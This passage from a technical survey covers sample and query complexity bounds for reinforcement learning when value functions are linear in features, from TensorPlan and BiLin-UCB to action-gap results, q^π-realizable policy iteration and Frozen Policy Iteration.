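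### From a linear v* to a linear q*

In 2022, Weisz and colleagues extended TensorPlan to two more classes of MDPs. The first extension follows directly from the fact that TensorPlan queries only states the agent can reach from the start, so v* needs to be linear only at those states. This class includes MDPs in which v* and q* are both linear at all reachable states.

The second extension covers the case where q* is linear and transitions are deterministic, though rewards may be random. It uses a new MDP in which every action takes effect one step late. A state of the new MDP is a pair (s, a), where a is the action the agent has already chosen for s. When the agent chooses a′, it receives the reward for taking a in s and moves to (s′, a′), where s′ is the state that a leads to from s.

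The optimal value of the pair (s, a) in the new MDP is q*(s, a), so the features of state-action pairs become features of states, and v* is linear in them. Adding a start state, where the agent chooses its first action, raises H and d by 1 each. TensorPlan can plan in the new MDP, and each query to the new MDP needs at most one query to the original.

The delay does no harm when transitions are deterministic, because s′ is fixed and the agent can choose a′ in advance. With random transitions, the agent has to choose a′ before it knows s′. Suppose a leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each, left gives a reward of 1 in x and 0 in y, and right gives 0 in x and 1 in y. An agent that sees the next state before choosing always earns 1, so q*(s, a) = 1, but one that has to choose in advance earns only 1/2 on average.

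The two Bellman equations show the difference more generally:

v*(s) = max over a of (r(s, a) + E[v*(S′)])

q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of q*(S′, a′)].

For v*, the maximum is outside the expectation, so one of A linear expressions must be zero, but for q* it is inside, so the best a′ can differ between next states. With N possible next states, there are A^N ways to assign an action to each, and a product covering them all needs one factor for each assignment. For two actions and ten next states, the product has 1,024 factors instead of two, and the tensor would have 11^1024 entries when d = 10.

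In 2020, Weisz and colleagues asked how many queries are necessary when q* is linear and the number of actions is constant. Their 2022 paper leaves the question open for random transitions, and no later paper appears to have settled it. *Frozen Policy Iteration*, from 2026, does not address this case because Ke and colleagues assume deterministic transitions and action-values that are linear for every policy. They also point out that deterministic transitions are common in benchmarks. In simulated control tasks such as CartPole, randomness comes mainly from the start state.

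### When v* and q* are both linear everywhere

*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proved that polynomially many episodes are enough if v* and q* are both linear on the whole state space, even with infinitely many actions and random transitions. Its algorithm, BiLin-UCB, must be given all features in advance but runs episodes only from the start state.

Let φ(s, a) be the features for q* and ψ(s) those for v*. A guess now consists of two weight vectors, w for q* and θ for v*. Its one-step error is

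⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ − r(s, a) − E[⟨ψ(S′), θ⟩].

For the true weights w* and θ*, this error is zero for every action in every state, and not just for one action. It contains no maximum either, because the second guess predicts v*(S′) directly. Subtracting the error of the true weights, which is zero, gives

⟨φ(s, a), w − w*⟩ − E[⟨ψ(S′), θ − θ*⟩].

This is linear in the difference between the guess and the truth, so the planner does not need a product over actions. It also stays linear when the planner averages it over many states.

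The maximum returns as a condition that links the two guesses. The value of a state is that of its best action, so a guess is admissible only if

max over a of ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ = ⟨ψ(s), θ⟩ for every state s.

The planner knows all features, so it can check this condition without any queries. The nonlinear part of the problem therefore requires computing time but no data.

BiLin-UCB chooses the guess with the highest predicted value at the start among the admissible guesses that satisfy constraints from earlier data. It then runs a batch of episodes in which the agent takes the action with the largest ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, and averages the one-step errors at each stage. If all the averages are zero, the predictions cancel over the episode as they do in TensorPlan, and the policy is optimal. The cancellation requires admissibility because otherwise the value θ predicts for a state could differ from the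 value w predicts for the best action there, and the difference would remain in the sum.

If an average is not zero, the algorithm adds a constraint for that stage. Each such failure adds a linearly independent vector with d entries, where d is the total number of features for both functions. Without noise, there are therefore at most d failures per stage and dH in total. With ten features for each function and H = 10, that is at most 200 failures, regardless of the number of actions. By comparison, TensorPlan's tensor for ten features and ten actions has about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ entries.

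Du and colleagues call this structure bilinear because the average error is the inner product of two vectors, one that depends on the guess under test and one that depends on the policy that collected the data. The planner can therefore test all guesses at once on the same episodes. With noise, about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough for accuracy ε, up to logarithmic factors. The result does not bound the running time, since finding the best admissible guess is again a difficult optimisation problem.

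### Why reachable states are not enough

If v* and q* are linear only at states the agent can reach, the 2022 lower bound for polynomially many actions applies, even though values at unreachable states have no effect on the best policy.

The hypercube MDPs behind this bound show what goes wrong. In these MDPs, the episode ends as soon as the agent finishes a round at a corner close to the secret w*. Suppose a planner tests whether some corner w′ is the secret, using a state in which a round has just ended exactly at w′. Let c be the product of the penalties so far. With the weights for w′, the state features predict the value c, because the agent would already be at the secret corner if w′ were the secret.

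But every action in this state flips a coordinate that the agent would have to correct in a later round. The action features therefore predict c · g(1)² for every action, where g is the penalty function. For p = 8 coordinates, this is about 0.77c. The two predictions differ, so the guess w′ is not admissible if the condition has to hold everywhere.

But if the secret is w′, the agent cannot reach this state, because the episode would have ended when it picked w′. The disagreement is therefore not evidence against w′. The same is true for every other possible secret. Checking the condition at all states would reject every guess, including the correct one, and checking it only at reachable states requires knowing which states are reachable, which depends on the secret.

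### What the planner learns from the list of states

If the planner had a list of the reachable states, it could delete all others. Both value functions would then be linear on every remaining state, and BiLin-UCB would need only polynomially many episodes. In the hypercube MDPs, the list alone would reveal w*, because corners close to w* end the episode and the states that would otherwise follow them are missing from the list.

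This leads to an exponential difference between global and local access. Deleting the unreachable states from the hypercube MDPs makes v* and q* linear everywhere. Under global access, the planner receives the shortened list of states and needs few queries. Under local access, it could never have encountered the deleted states, so deleting them changes nothing and it still needs exponentially many queries. Weisz and colleagues knew of no earlier exponential separation in query counts between the two kinds of access.

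They consider linearity at reachable states the more realistic assumption. In robotics, for example, the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape, and features that make both functions linear everywhere would have to encode it. Under this weaker assumption, TensorPlan still guarantees a polynomial number of queries, but only when the number of actions is fixed.

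## When determinism, action gaps or expert advice make planning easier

The planners in the previous section need few actions or a second linear value function. Other results allow any number of actions but restrict the process or give the planner extra help. The oldest of these, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013), assumes that rewards and transitions are deterministic and that q* is linear. It proves that an agent can then learn from ordinary episodes, without a simulator, and act suboptimally in at most d of them.

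### Deterministic rewards and transitions

The algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, keeps a set of weight vectors that fit everything it has observed. In each state, it computes the highest value that any of these vectors gives to each action, then takes the action with the largest such value. After each episode, it turns the observed rewards into new constraints on the weights.

To see why every suboptimal episode removes a dimension, call a state-action pair settled if all remaining weight vectors give it the same value. That value is q*(s, a), because the true weights θ* are always among them. If every pair in an episode is settled, the agent has acted optimally. In each state, it chose the action with the highest possible value under the remaining weight vectors. Since the pair is settled, this is the action's true value, and it is at least as high as the true value of any other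 action because θ* is among the remaining vectors.

If some pairs are not settled, consider the last of them, (s, a). All actions after it are settled and therefore optimal, so the rewards from (s, a) to the end of the episode add up to exactly q*(s, a). This gives the equation

⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ = total reward from (s, a) onwards.

The remaining weight vectors gave different values for this pair, so the equation does not follow from the earlier ones. Adding it lowers the dimension of the remaining set by one. This can happen at most d times, or dH times if each stage has its own weights. The start state may change from episode to episode. Wen and Van Roy also prove that no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee.

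In one experiment, the agent moves along a chain of 50 states and gets a reward only if it moves right 49 times in a row. An agent that explores at random needs about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes on average to earn the reward once. With 20 features per stage, one of which was q* itself, constraint propagation learned the route in about 900 episodes, close to the bound of 1,000.

The computation is also fast when there are few enough actions to compare one by one. Each step solves linear programs in time polynomial in d, the number of actions, the number of stored constraints and the number of digits in the data. The remaining weight vectors form a convex set because every constraint concerns an action that the agent took. TensorPlan has to search a set that is not convex because its constraints require only that some action has zero error.

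### How little noise restores the hardness

Weisz and colleagues stress that in the original hard family, which has exponentially many actions, only the last-stage rewards are random. In the example with 4,001 features and 25 stages, constraint propagation would act suboptimally in at most 4,001 episodes if every last-stage action always gave its average reward. With the random rewards, a sound planner needs at least 7.8 million queries for a single decision.

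These averages are exponentially small in H, but writing them down takes only on the order of H binary digits, so a deterministic planner can work with them exactly. It needs the exact values. If the simulator rounded the last-stage rewards to seven decimal places, they would all become 0. The process would still be deterministic, and the features would still predict q* to within 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, but a planner could find the secret action only by trying actions, which takes about 243 million queries on average.

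In a deterministic problem, the error an algorithm can tolerate depends on the action gap ρ, the smallest difference in q* between a best action and a suboptimal one, over all states. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds an optimal policy with on the order of d trajectories if the misspecification is at most a constant times ρ/√d. The earlier lower bound for approximately linear features shows that no algorithm with polynomially many samples can tolerate a larger error, up to logarithmic factors. In the rounded example, ρ is at most 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ and √d is about 63, so the features would have to be accurate to about 10⁻⁹.

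### Exactly optimal actions from approximate values

With a simulator, a large enough action gap also makes stochastic problems tractable. Du and colleagues proved that a planner that has global access and knows the gap ρ can, with high probability, find an exactly optimal policy using a number of queries polynomial in d, H and 1/ρ. Their theorem assumes that every policy's value function is linear in the features, but the proof uses only the linearity of q*.

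The planner works backwards from the last stage. Suppose it already has an optimal policy for all stages after h. It then does the following:

1. Choose a small set of state-action pairs at stage h whose features cover all directions well.
2. From each pair, simulate many episodes to the end, following the optimal policy after the first action, and average the total rewards.
3. Extend these averages to all other pairs at stage h with a linear fit.
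4. In each state, choose the action with the highest predicted value.

The averages in step 2 are unbiased estimates of q* because all later actions are optimal. If every prediction in step 3 is within ρ/2 of q*, the action in step 4 is optimal, and the planner can move on to stage h − 1.

Least-squares value iteration uses its predictions for one stage as data for the stage before, so errors in those predictions carry over. The planner of Du and colleagues carries over only the choice of actions, which small prediction errors do not change. The data for each stage therefore contain only new sampling errors, which the fit enlarges once.

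In the earlier example with d = 50 and H = 10, least-squares value iteration needed every average to be accurate to within about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² to predict first-stage values to within 0.1. If the gap is 0.2, accuracy to within 0.01 at every stage is enough, because the 289-pair design enlarges errors by at most a factor of 10. A standard concentration bound then gives about 10¹¹ queries for a 99 percent chance of success, compared with 10²⁷ for least-squares value iteration.

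An action gap rules out the tiny values that the original hard family depends on. In that family, the secret action has a value of at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ at the last stage, so the gap can be no larger. The hypercube family also depends on tiny values, because the payoff still available shrinks by at least 22 percent with every completed round.

The condition is restrictive, however, because it has to hold in every state. If two actions in some state differ in value by 0.001, choosing the worse one loses almost no value, but the planner still has to distinguish them. Otherwise its policy for later stages is only nearly optimal, and the averages in step 2 estimate the values of that policy, which need not be linear. The fit can then enlarge the small deviation at every earlier stage. Exact ties are harmless because the tied actions have the same value. A process with a very large number of states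 will often have some near-ties, and the bound grows with 1/ρ² even if an agent rarely encounters them.

### Late stages that an online learner never sees

Without a simulator, a gap does not prevent exponential sample complexity. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) constructed MDPs with a linear q* and a gap of at least 1/24. An online learner in these MDPs needs 2^Ω(min(d, H)) samples to find a policy within 0.05 of the optimum, even if it only has to succeed with probability 0.1.

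The construction again gives each action a its own unit vector v_a, with all inner products between −1/6 and 1/6. There is a state x_a for each action and one terminal state, and an episode starts in a random x_a. If the agent takes another action b in x_a, it moves to x_b with probability

p(a, b) = 1/3 + ⟨v_a, v_b⟩,

which is between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the terminal state. The secret action a* is an exception. It always leads to the terminal state and gives a reward of p(a, a*). Every other action b has a reward of −p(a, b)/3 before the last stage.

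The features of action b in state x_a are p(a, b) · v_b, and the weight vector is v_a*. (One additional feature covers the terminal state and the case b = a.) To check the Bellman equation for a wrong action, note that the best action in x_b is a*, which is worth 1/3 + ⟨v_b, v_a*⟩. Therefore

q*(x_a, b) = −p(a, b)/3 + p(a, b) · (1/3 + ⟨v_b, v_a*⟩) = p(a, b) · ⟨v_b, v_a*⟩,

which is the value that the features predict. The negative reward cancels the part of the future value that does not depend on the secret. The secret action is worth at least 1/6 and every other action at most 1/8, which gives the gap of 1/24.

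In the original hard family, values shrink towards the last stage, while here they stay the same and the probability of reaching that stage shrinks instead. Each step leads to the terminal state with probability at least 1/2, so with 25 stages at most one episode in 17 million reaches the last one. Before the last stage, the rewards and transitions of wrong actions are the same for every possible secret.

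Suppose there are again e²⁰ actions. Keeping their inner products within this bound takes about 5,760 dimensions. A learner that plays a million episodes has at most a 6 percent chance of reaching the last stage. It takes fewer than two actions per episode on average before the terminal state, so for some choice of the secret action a*, the chance that it has tried a* is at most about 0.4 percent. If it does neither, it has learned nothing about which action is best.

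A planner with a simulator can query the last stage directly. Wrong actions there earn rewards of up to 1/8, and at most 5,760 well-chosen queries determine v_a*. The simulator therefore makes an exponential difference in the number of samples needed. Wang and colleagues point out that, by contrast, the best known sample bounds with and without a simulator are nearly the same in MDPs with few states and no features.

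Wang and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even if some policy can reach every state with a reasonable probability. This answers the objection that the example is unfair because it depends on states that are almost impossible to reach. They change the construction so that a* leads to a special state from which the agent can go anywhere. Some policy then reaches every state, but the learner has to find a* before it can use that policy.

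It matters more that the proof needs exponentially many actions. Wang and colleagues left open whether a number of samples polynomial in A, d and H is enough. The later hypercube bound rules this out when no gap is assumed, but its gaps are exponentially small in late rounds, so it does not answer the question for a constant gap.

### When errors do not hide in rare states

Wang and colleagues also give an online algorithm that works when there is an action gap and one of two further conditions holds. It uses a polynomial number of trajectories, and that number does not depend on the number of actions.

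The first condition limits how unevenly a policy's losses are distributed. Let L be the amount by which a policy's value falls short of the optimum in the state that it reaches at some stage. The condition requires

E[L²] ≤ C · (E[L])²

for every policy and every stage, with a moderate constant C. The second condition, hypercontractivity, requires the same kind of evenness from the features. For every direction u, the quantity X = ⟨φ(s, a), u⟩ has to satisfy

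E[X⁴] ≤ C · (E[X²])².

If the features have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, for example, C is 3.

Both conditions fail badly in the hard MDPs. Suppose that, with probability p, a policy reaches some stage without entering the terminal state and then loses a fixed amount ℓ. In the terminal state, it loses nothing. Then E[L²] = pℓ² and (E[L])² = p²ℓ², so C must be at least 1/p. At the last of 25 stages, 1/p is at least 17 million. Because the features of the best action in the terminal state are zero, the same calculation shows that the constant in the second condition must also be at least 1/p.

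The algorithm adapts an earlier method called Difference Maximization Q-learning. It fits each stage to total rewards from real episodes in which the agent acts greedily at later stages. Before using this data, it checks whether the features the agent encounters at later stages resemble those in the data for those stages. If they do not, it returns to the later stages and learns them from the new data.

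Even after this check, the greedy policy may choose wrong actions in a small fraction of states, so a few of the total rewards are too low. Either condition keeps these errors from distorting the fit too much. The earlier method also tried actions uniformly at random, so it needed at least proportionally more samples as the number of actions grew. Wang and colleagues instead sample actions from an optimal design over the features in the current state. The average leverage is then at most d², compared with d for a design over all states.

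### Going back to earlier states

The example above becomes easy if the learner can save its position and return to it. It can then repeat each step until it avoids the terminal state, which takes at most six attempts on average. It reaches the last stage after about 144 attempts, instead of 17 million episodes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, prove that this works in general when there is a known gap. In their setting, the learner finishes an episode and may then return to any state it visited in that episode and continue from there. They compare this form of local access to saved games in a video game.

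The algorithm gives every action an optimistic value, which is its predicted value plus a bonus b(s, a). The bonus is large if the data contain little information about the action's features. With high probability, the optimistic value is at least q*(s, a) and at most q*(s, a) + 2b(s, a). Therefore, if the agent takes the action with the highest optimistic value, it loses at most 2b(s, a) compared with the best action. If 2b(s, a) is less than the gap, the action must be optimal.

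After an episode, the algorithm goes through the steps from last to first. If the bonus at a step is still too large, it returns to the state there and collects more data. It updates an earlier step only once the bonus at the next step is small enough. This keeps data from suboptimal later actions out of the earlier fits, much as the exact policy does in the planner of Du and colleagues. Unlike that planner, the algorithm needs good actions only for the states it encounters, not for all states in advance.

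For an average loss of ε per episode, the algorithm needs on the order of d²H⁷/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors and provided there are enough episodes. The number of returns to earlier states is at most of order d²H⁵/ρ², which does not depend on ε, so as ε shrinks, returns make up a smaller share of the data and the process looks more like ordinary online learning. The running time is of order d²A per sample because the agent compares all actions in each state, so it is still exponential when there are exponentially many actions.

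When q* is linear and the number of actions is unlimited, the worst-case number of samples needed depends on the type of access and the action gap as follows.

| | Simulator for all states | Episodes with returns to earlier states | Episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum gap | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Known constant gap | Polynomial | Polynomial | Exponential |

Deterministic transitions remove the difference between the last two columns if every episode starts in the same state, because the learner can return to any earlier state by repeating the actions that led there. With an action gap, polynomially many samples are therefore enough even if the rewards are noisy. If the start state is random, repeating the actions may not lead back to the same state, so Ke and colleagues list a fixed start state among the conditions of the known algorithms for deterministic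 transitions.

A learner with only a fixed dataset has even less control. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in 2020 that such a learner can need exponentially many samples just to estimate the value of a given policy, even if the action-values of every policy are linear and the data cover all feature directions well. Their construction does not make the problem hard for a planner with a simulator, but Weisz and colleagues note that it also uses values that shrink geometrically from stage to stage.

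### Features in the convex hull of a few others

With a simulator, a condition on the features can replace the action-gap assumption. Shariff and Szepesvári (2020) proved polynomial bounds for the case where every state-action pair's feature vector is a weighted average (a convex combination) of the feature vectors of a few known pairs, called the core set.

If value iteration samples only the m core pairs at each stage, it never has to extrapolate, so the fit does not enlarge errors. The error recursion becomes

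E_h ≤ E_{h+1} + β,

where β is the sampling error. Errors add up over the stages, with no factor of √d. By the same calculation as for least-squares value iteration, on the order of mH⁷/δ² queries are enough for a loss of δ, up to logarithmic factors.

The simplest example is state aggregation, which divides all state-action pairs into groups and gives each group a feature that is 1 for its members and 0 otherwise. One pair from each group forms a core set. Wen and Van Roy show that, in deterministic MDPs with such features and a misspecification of η, their algorithm loses at most 2ηH(H + 1) per episode, except in at most as many episodes as there are groups. Here too, the bound has no factor of √d, because the algorithm never extrapolates.

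The hard family with exponentially many actions has no small core set. At the start state, all actions have feature vectors of the same length, and no other feature vector in the MDP is longer. A weighted average of different vectors of at most this length is always shorter, so none of the start-state vectors is an average of others. The core set must therefore contain all 485 million of them. The convex hull condition excludes the many nearly orthogonal directions that the construction uses to hide the secret action.

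This also makes the condition demanding, because the number of corners of a set of feature vectors can easily be exponential in the dimension. A cube in 50 dimensions, for example, has about 10¹⁵ corners, and the core set would have to include all of them.

### A few answers from an expert

An expert who knows the best action in any state can also replace the missing information. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, Amortila, Jiang, Madeka and Foster assume that v* is linear and that the learner can return to earlier states. Their algorithm needs on the order of d expert answers, up to logarithmic factors, and a number of simulator calls polynomial in d, H, A and 1/ε.

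The saving is easiest to see in comparison with TensorPlan. When a guess θ fails in some state, TensorPlan learns only that one of the A actions must have zero error, which is a condition on a product of A factors. If the expert names the best action, the learner knows which factor is zero. It gets a single linear equation,

r(s, a) + E[⟨φ(S′), θ⟩] = ⟨φ(s), θ⟩,

where a is the expert's action. The failed guess violates this equation and satisfies all earlier ones, so the equation is new. Without noise, there can therefore be at most d failures, and the number of actions no longer appears in the exponent.

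In the two-step example from the previous section, the first guess fails in state x. The expert answers "left", which gives θ₁ = 0.4. The next guess fails in y, where the expert answers "right", which gives θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. These two answers determine the weights (0.4, 0.6), whereas the constraints that TensorPlan stored left four candidates. The learner also only has to solve linear equations to find a weight vector that fits, instead of a combinatorial problem.

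In both hard families, the expert's answers reveal the secret. With exponentially many actions, one answer at the start state is enough, because the best action there is a*. In the hypercube MDPs, each answer in the first round identifies a coordinate that the agent still has to flip, until the expert fixes the corner. With 400 coordinates, of which between 100 and 300 are wrong at the start, the agent needs at most 301 answers to learn the secret. Without the expert, the lower bound was about 5 × 10¹⁵ queries per decision.

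Amortila and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any learner limited to polynomially many simulator calls needs at least on the order of √d expert answers, up to logarithmic factors. This lower bound and the upper bound leave open whether the true number is closer to √d or to d.

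## Features that are linear for every policy or closed under dynamic programming

Most results in the previous section restrict the process or give the planner extra help. Two conditions from the first section instead require more of the features. Under q^π-realizability, the action-values of every policy are linear, which suits policy iteration. Under linear Bellman completeness, linear functions stay linear after a step of dynamic programming, which suits value iteration. With global access to a simulator, either condition allows planning with polynomially many queries, even if there are exponentially many actions. Without a simulator, the main obstacle is running time.

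### Policy iteration with rollouts

A rollout is a simulated episode that starts with a given state-action pair (s, a) and then follows a fixed policy π. Its expected total reward is q^π(s, a), so the average total reward over many rollouts estimates this value. Unlike least-squares value iteration, this method doesn't use predicted values of later states.

The policy iteration of Lattimore and colleagues uses such estimates in MDPs with a discount factor γ. The planner first chooses a small set of informative pairs by experimental design, at most 289 of them for d = 50. It then starts with any policy and repeats three steps:

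1. From each chosen pair, simulate many rollouts of the current policy and average their discounted rewards.
2. Extend the averages to all other pairs by weighted least squares.
3. Let the next policy take the action with the highest predicted value in each state.

The planner does not have to write out any policy, because the fitted weights determine the action in every state.

Suppose all predictions are within η of q^π. The action with the highest prediction then has a q^π within 2η of the best. Let L be the most that π loses against the optimum from any state, and L′ the same for the next policy. Then

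L′ ≤ γL + 2η/(1 − γ).

The first term is the loss from taking the best first action and following π afterwards. The second is the cost of giving up as much as 2η at every step. After k iterations, the loss is therefore at most

2η/(1 − γ)² + γ^k/(1 − γ).

The fit multiplies errors by about √(2d), but only once per iteration. A bad fit can produce a worse policy, but the next rollouts measure that policy's returns. This argument requires q^π to be linear for every policy the iteration might produce, and planning can become hard again when only some policies have linear values.

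For example, let d = 50 and γ = 0.9, and allow a loss of 1 when the total reward is at most 10. If the features are exact, 29 iterations are enough when measurements are accurate to 0.00025. A standard concentration bound then gives about 10¹⁶ simulator calls, compared with 10²⁷ for least-squares value iteration with ten stages.

If the features have a misspecification of ε, measuring much more accurately than ε helps little. Lattimore and colleagues prove that about d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) simulator calls, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a loss of order √d · ε/(1 − γ)². The misspecification is multiplied by √d, as in the one-state problem, and also by the horizon factor 1/(1 − γ)².

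### Why the hard family violates the condition

We have already shown by counting dimensions that the hard MDPs with exponentially many actions are not q^π-realizable. The reason is easier to see in a small MDP from this family, with two stages, 26 actions and 26 features. The vectors of the first 25 actions are the coordinate vectors in 25 dimensions. The last action, b, has the vector whose first 15 entries are 1/5 and whose other 10 entries are −1/5. All the vectors have length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors is 0 or ±1/5, as the construction requires.

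At the start, the features of an action are 2 · (0.6, v_a). Since 15 − 10 = 5, they satisfy

φ(start, b) = (sum of φ over the first 15 actions − sum of φ over the next 10) / 5.

Any linear function must satisfy the same equation. If the secret action is the first one and the reward scale is ε = 1/4, the secret action is worth 0.8, the other coordinate actions are worth 0.3 each, and b is worth 0.4. These values satisfy the equation, because (0.8 + 14 · 0.3 − 10 · 0.3)/5 = 0.4.

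Suppose we change the optimal policy only in the state that follows b, so that it repeats b there and gets nothing, instead of taking the secret action. The value of b at the start falls from 0.4 to 0 and the other 25 values stay the same, so the 26 values no longer fit the equation. Any linear function must be wrong by at least 0.4/6, or about 0.067, for at least one of the 26 actions.

Under q^π-realizability, this change of policy could not affect the value of b, so all actions in the state after b would have to be equally good. More generally, if a pair's features are a combination of other pairs' features, and a later state can be reached from this pair but not from the others, then the choice of action in that later state cannot matter. In the hard family, the reward is hidden by violating this rule in almost every state. The online algorithms below rely on the rule.

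### Finding informative pairs under local access

The experimental design requires global access, which can be hard to provide. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that moves objects. A planner that picks positions and velocities freely will often request states in which objects overlap. Restoring a saved state avoids this problem.

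The planner Confident MC-LSPI finds informative state-action pairs as it runs. It keeps a list of pairs, called the core set, and the matrix V = λI + Σ φφᵀ, where the sum runs over the list and λ is a small positive number. A pair is covered if φᵀV⁻¹φ is at most 1, which means the fit can predict its value reliably. The planner runs policy iteration with rollouts from the core set and checks whether every action is covered in each state it encounters. If it finds a pair that is not covered, it adds the pair to the core set and restarts policy iteration.

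Each added pair's features point in a sufficiently new direction, so the planner can add only on the order of d pairs, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 50, γ = 0.9, a target loss of 1 and weights of length at most 10, the bound is about 3,400 pairs. The rollouts in the last run of policy iteration never encounter an uncovered action, so the final policy is good from the start state, even though the fit may be wrong in parts of the MDP that the planner never visited.

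With exact features, the planner needs on the order of d³/(δ²(1 − γ)⁸) simulator calls to achieve a loss of δ. The number of calls does not depend on the number of actions, but the running time does, because the planner checks every action in each state. Both are polynomial when the number of actions is polynomial.

Weisz, György and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs*, improve the method in two ways. The first concerns the term 2η/(1 − γ) in the recursion for the loss, which arises because an inaccurate update can make the policy slightly worse at every step. Their planner changes an action only if

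q̂(s, current action) + η < (highest q̂ in s) − η,

where q̂ is the prediction. The new action is then certain to be better, so an update never lowers the policy's value. Keeping the old action costs at most 4η, and the recursion becomes

L′ ≤ γL + 4η.

In the example with γ = 0.9, the fitting errors now contribute at most 40η to the final loss instead of 200η. Prediction errors can therefore be five times larger, so 25 times fewer rollouts are enough.

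The second improvement avoids restarting. The planner, CAPI-QPI-Plan, maintains a series of improving policies. Once a state is covered for a policy, the planner never changes that policy's action there. A rollout that stays within covered states therefore remains valid for all later versions of the policy, and the planner can keep its old measurements when it finds a new direction.

Confident MC-Politex, also by Yin and colleagues, replaces the greedy update with a random choice that favours actions with high predicted values across all earlier iterations. The table compares the planners for misspecification ε, omitting logarithmic factors.

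| Planner | Access | Simulator calls | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration with a design | Global | d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) | √d · ε/(1 − γ)² |
| Confident MC-LSPI | Local | d²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) | √d · ε/(1 − γ)² |
| Confident MC-Politex | Local | d/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁵) | √d · ε/(1 − γ) |
| CAPI-QPI-Plan | Local | d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) | √d · ε/(1 − γ) |

No planner can do much better than the last row on loss. Weisz and colleagues prove that a loss of δ can require

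exp(Ω(dε²/(δ²(1 − γ)²)))

queries, even under global access. This is exponential in d unless δ is at least of order √d · ε/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors. The running time of CAPI-QPI-Plan is of order d⁴A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵), so under q^π-realizability and with a moderate number of actions, a planner with local access needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time.

### Online learning and states that can be skipped

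An online learner cannot return to a chosen state-action pair to measure it again each time its policy changes. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) nevertheless gives the first algorithm for this setting that finds a near-optimal policy with polynomially many interactions. The algorithm allows random transitions.

The algorithm is based on comparing q^π-realizable MDPs with linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. A q^π-realizable MDP differs from a linear one by having states where all actions have nearly the same value under every policy. If the agent follows some fixed rule in these states and treats them as part of the transition, the remaining process is a linear MDP.

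The first section had a small example of this. Two start actions with identical features lead to two different states, each with a single action and a reward of 1/2. This is not a linear MDP, because actions with identical features would need the same transition probabilities. But the later states offer no choice, so we can skip them. Both start actions then give a reward of 1/2 and end the episode, and the result is a linear MDP.

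Weisz's algorithm learns which states it can skip while running a second learning algorithm on the hidden linear MDP. It is computationally inefficient because, according to Ke and colleagues, it has to maintain a large and complicated set of possible solutions. They say that a later algorithm by Zakaria Mhammedi reduces the computation to a classification problem that penalizes some errors more than others, but that solving this problem can be NP-hard in the worst case. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would make every problem in the class NP solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

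### Frozen Policy Iteration

Frozen Policy Iteration, the algorithm of Ke and colleagues, is efficient in both respects but requires deterministic transitions. It allows noisy rewards and a different starting state in each episode, even one chosen by an adversary. The horizon H is fixed, and q^π-realizability need only hold approximately.

Online data is hard to reuse because a recorded total reward depends on the policy that produced it. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, then follows its current policy and receives a total reward of 5. If it later changes its action in one of the states that followed, 5 may no longer be a good estimate of the value of (s, a). With a simulator, the agent could go back to s and estimate the value again, but an online learner may never return to s.

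The algorithm prevents such changes. It keeps a separate list of data for each stage and uses a coverage test like the one for local access. In each episode, it does the following:

1. In each state, check whether the data for that stage cover all actions. If some action is uncovered, take it. Otherwise take the action with the highest predicted value.
2. After the episode, find the last stage at which the agent took an uncovered action.
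3. Add this state-action pair to the list for that stage, together with the total reward from there to the end. Discard the rest of the episode.

For each state, the prediction in step 1 uses only the data up to when all actions in that state first became covered. After that, the prediction never changes, so the action in that state stays fixed.

After the pair that the algorithm records in step 3, the agent visits only states whose actions are frozen. Transitions are deterministic, so every later policy would follow the same path from that pair. The recorded reward therefore remains a valid sample of the pair's value under every later policy, and the reward noise averages out in the fit.

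The rule from the small hard instance explains why the algorithm loses little value when it locks in a mistake by freezing an action too early, or when the optimal path passes through states it has never explored. Suppose the optimal path enters an unexplored state z. The features of the last covered pair before z are close to a combination of the features of recorded pairs, and the paths recorded from those pairs never pass through z. Changing the action in z can therefore change the value of the last covered pair but not the values of the recorded pairs. Under q^π-realizability, all actions in z must then have nearly the same value. Mistakes in covered states are small and add up over the H stages.

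Ke and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the agent loses more than δ is at most of order

d²H⁴/δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. For d = H = 10 and δ = 1, this is a million episodes before constants and logarithms. The target δ must be at least of order √d · H times the misspecification. These bad episodes need not all come at the beginning, because an unfamiliar start state can appear at any time.

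A second version of the algorithm runs several levels of accuracy at once, so it does not need a fixed δ. It explores an action at a finer level only if the coarser levels have not ruled it out. With exact features, its total loss over T episodes, the regret, is of order

√(d²H⁶T).

The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T. For H = 1, the loss bound's dependence on d and T is the best possible for linear bandits. Ke and colleagues attribute the bound's high power of H mainly to using several levels and expect it can be lowered. The running time is of order HT²A times a polynomial in d.

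They also tested the simpler version on two standard control tasks, cart-pole and inverted pendulum. Averaged over five runs, it learned better with freezing than without. The features came from dividing each coordinate of the state space into four tiles, which probably does not make every policy's values exactly linear. The experiments support freezing but do not test the theorem under its assumptions.

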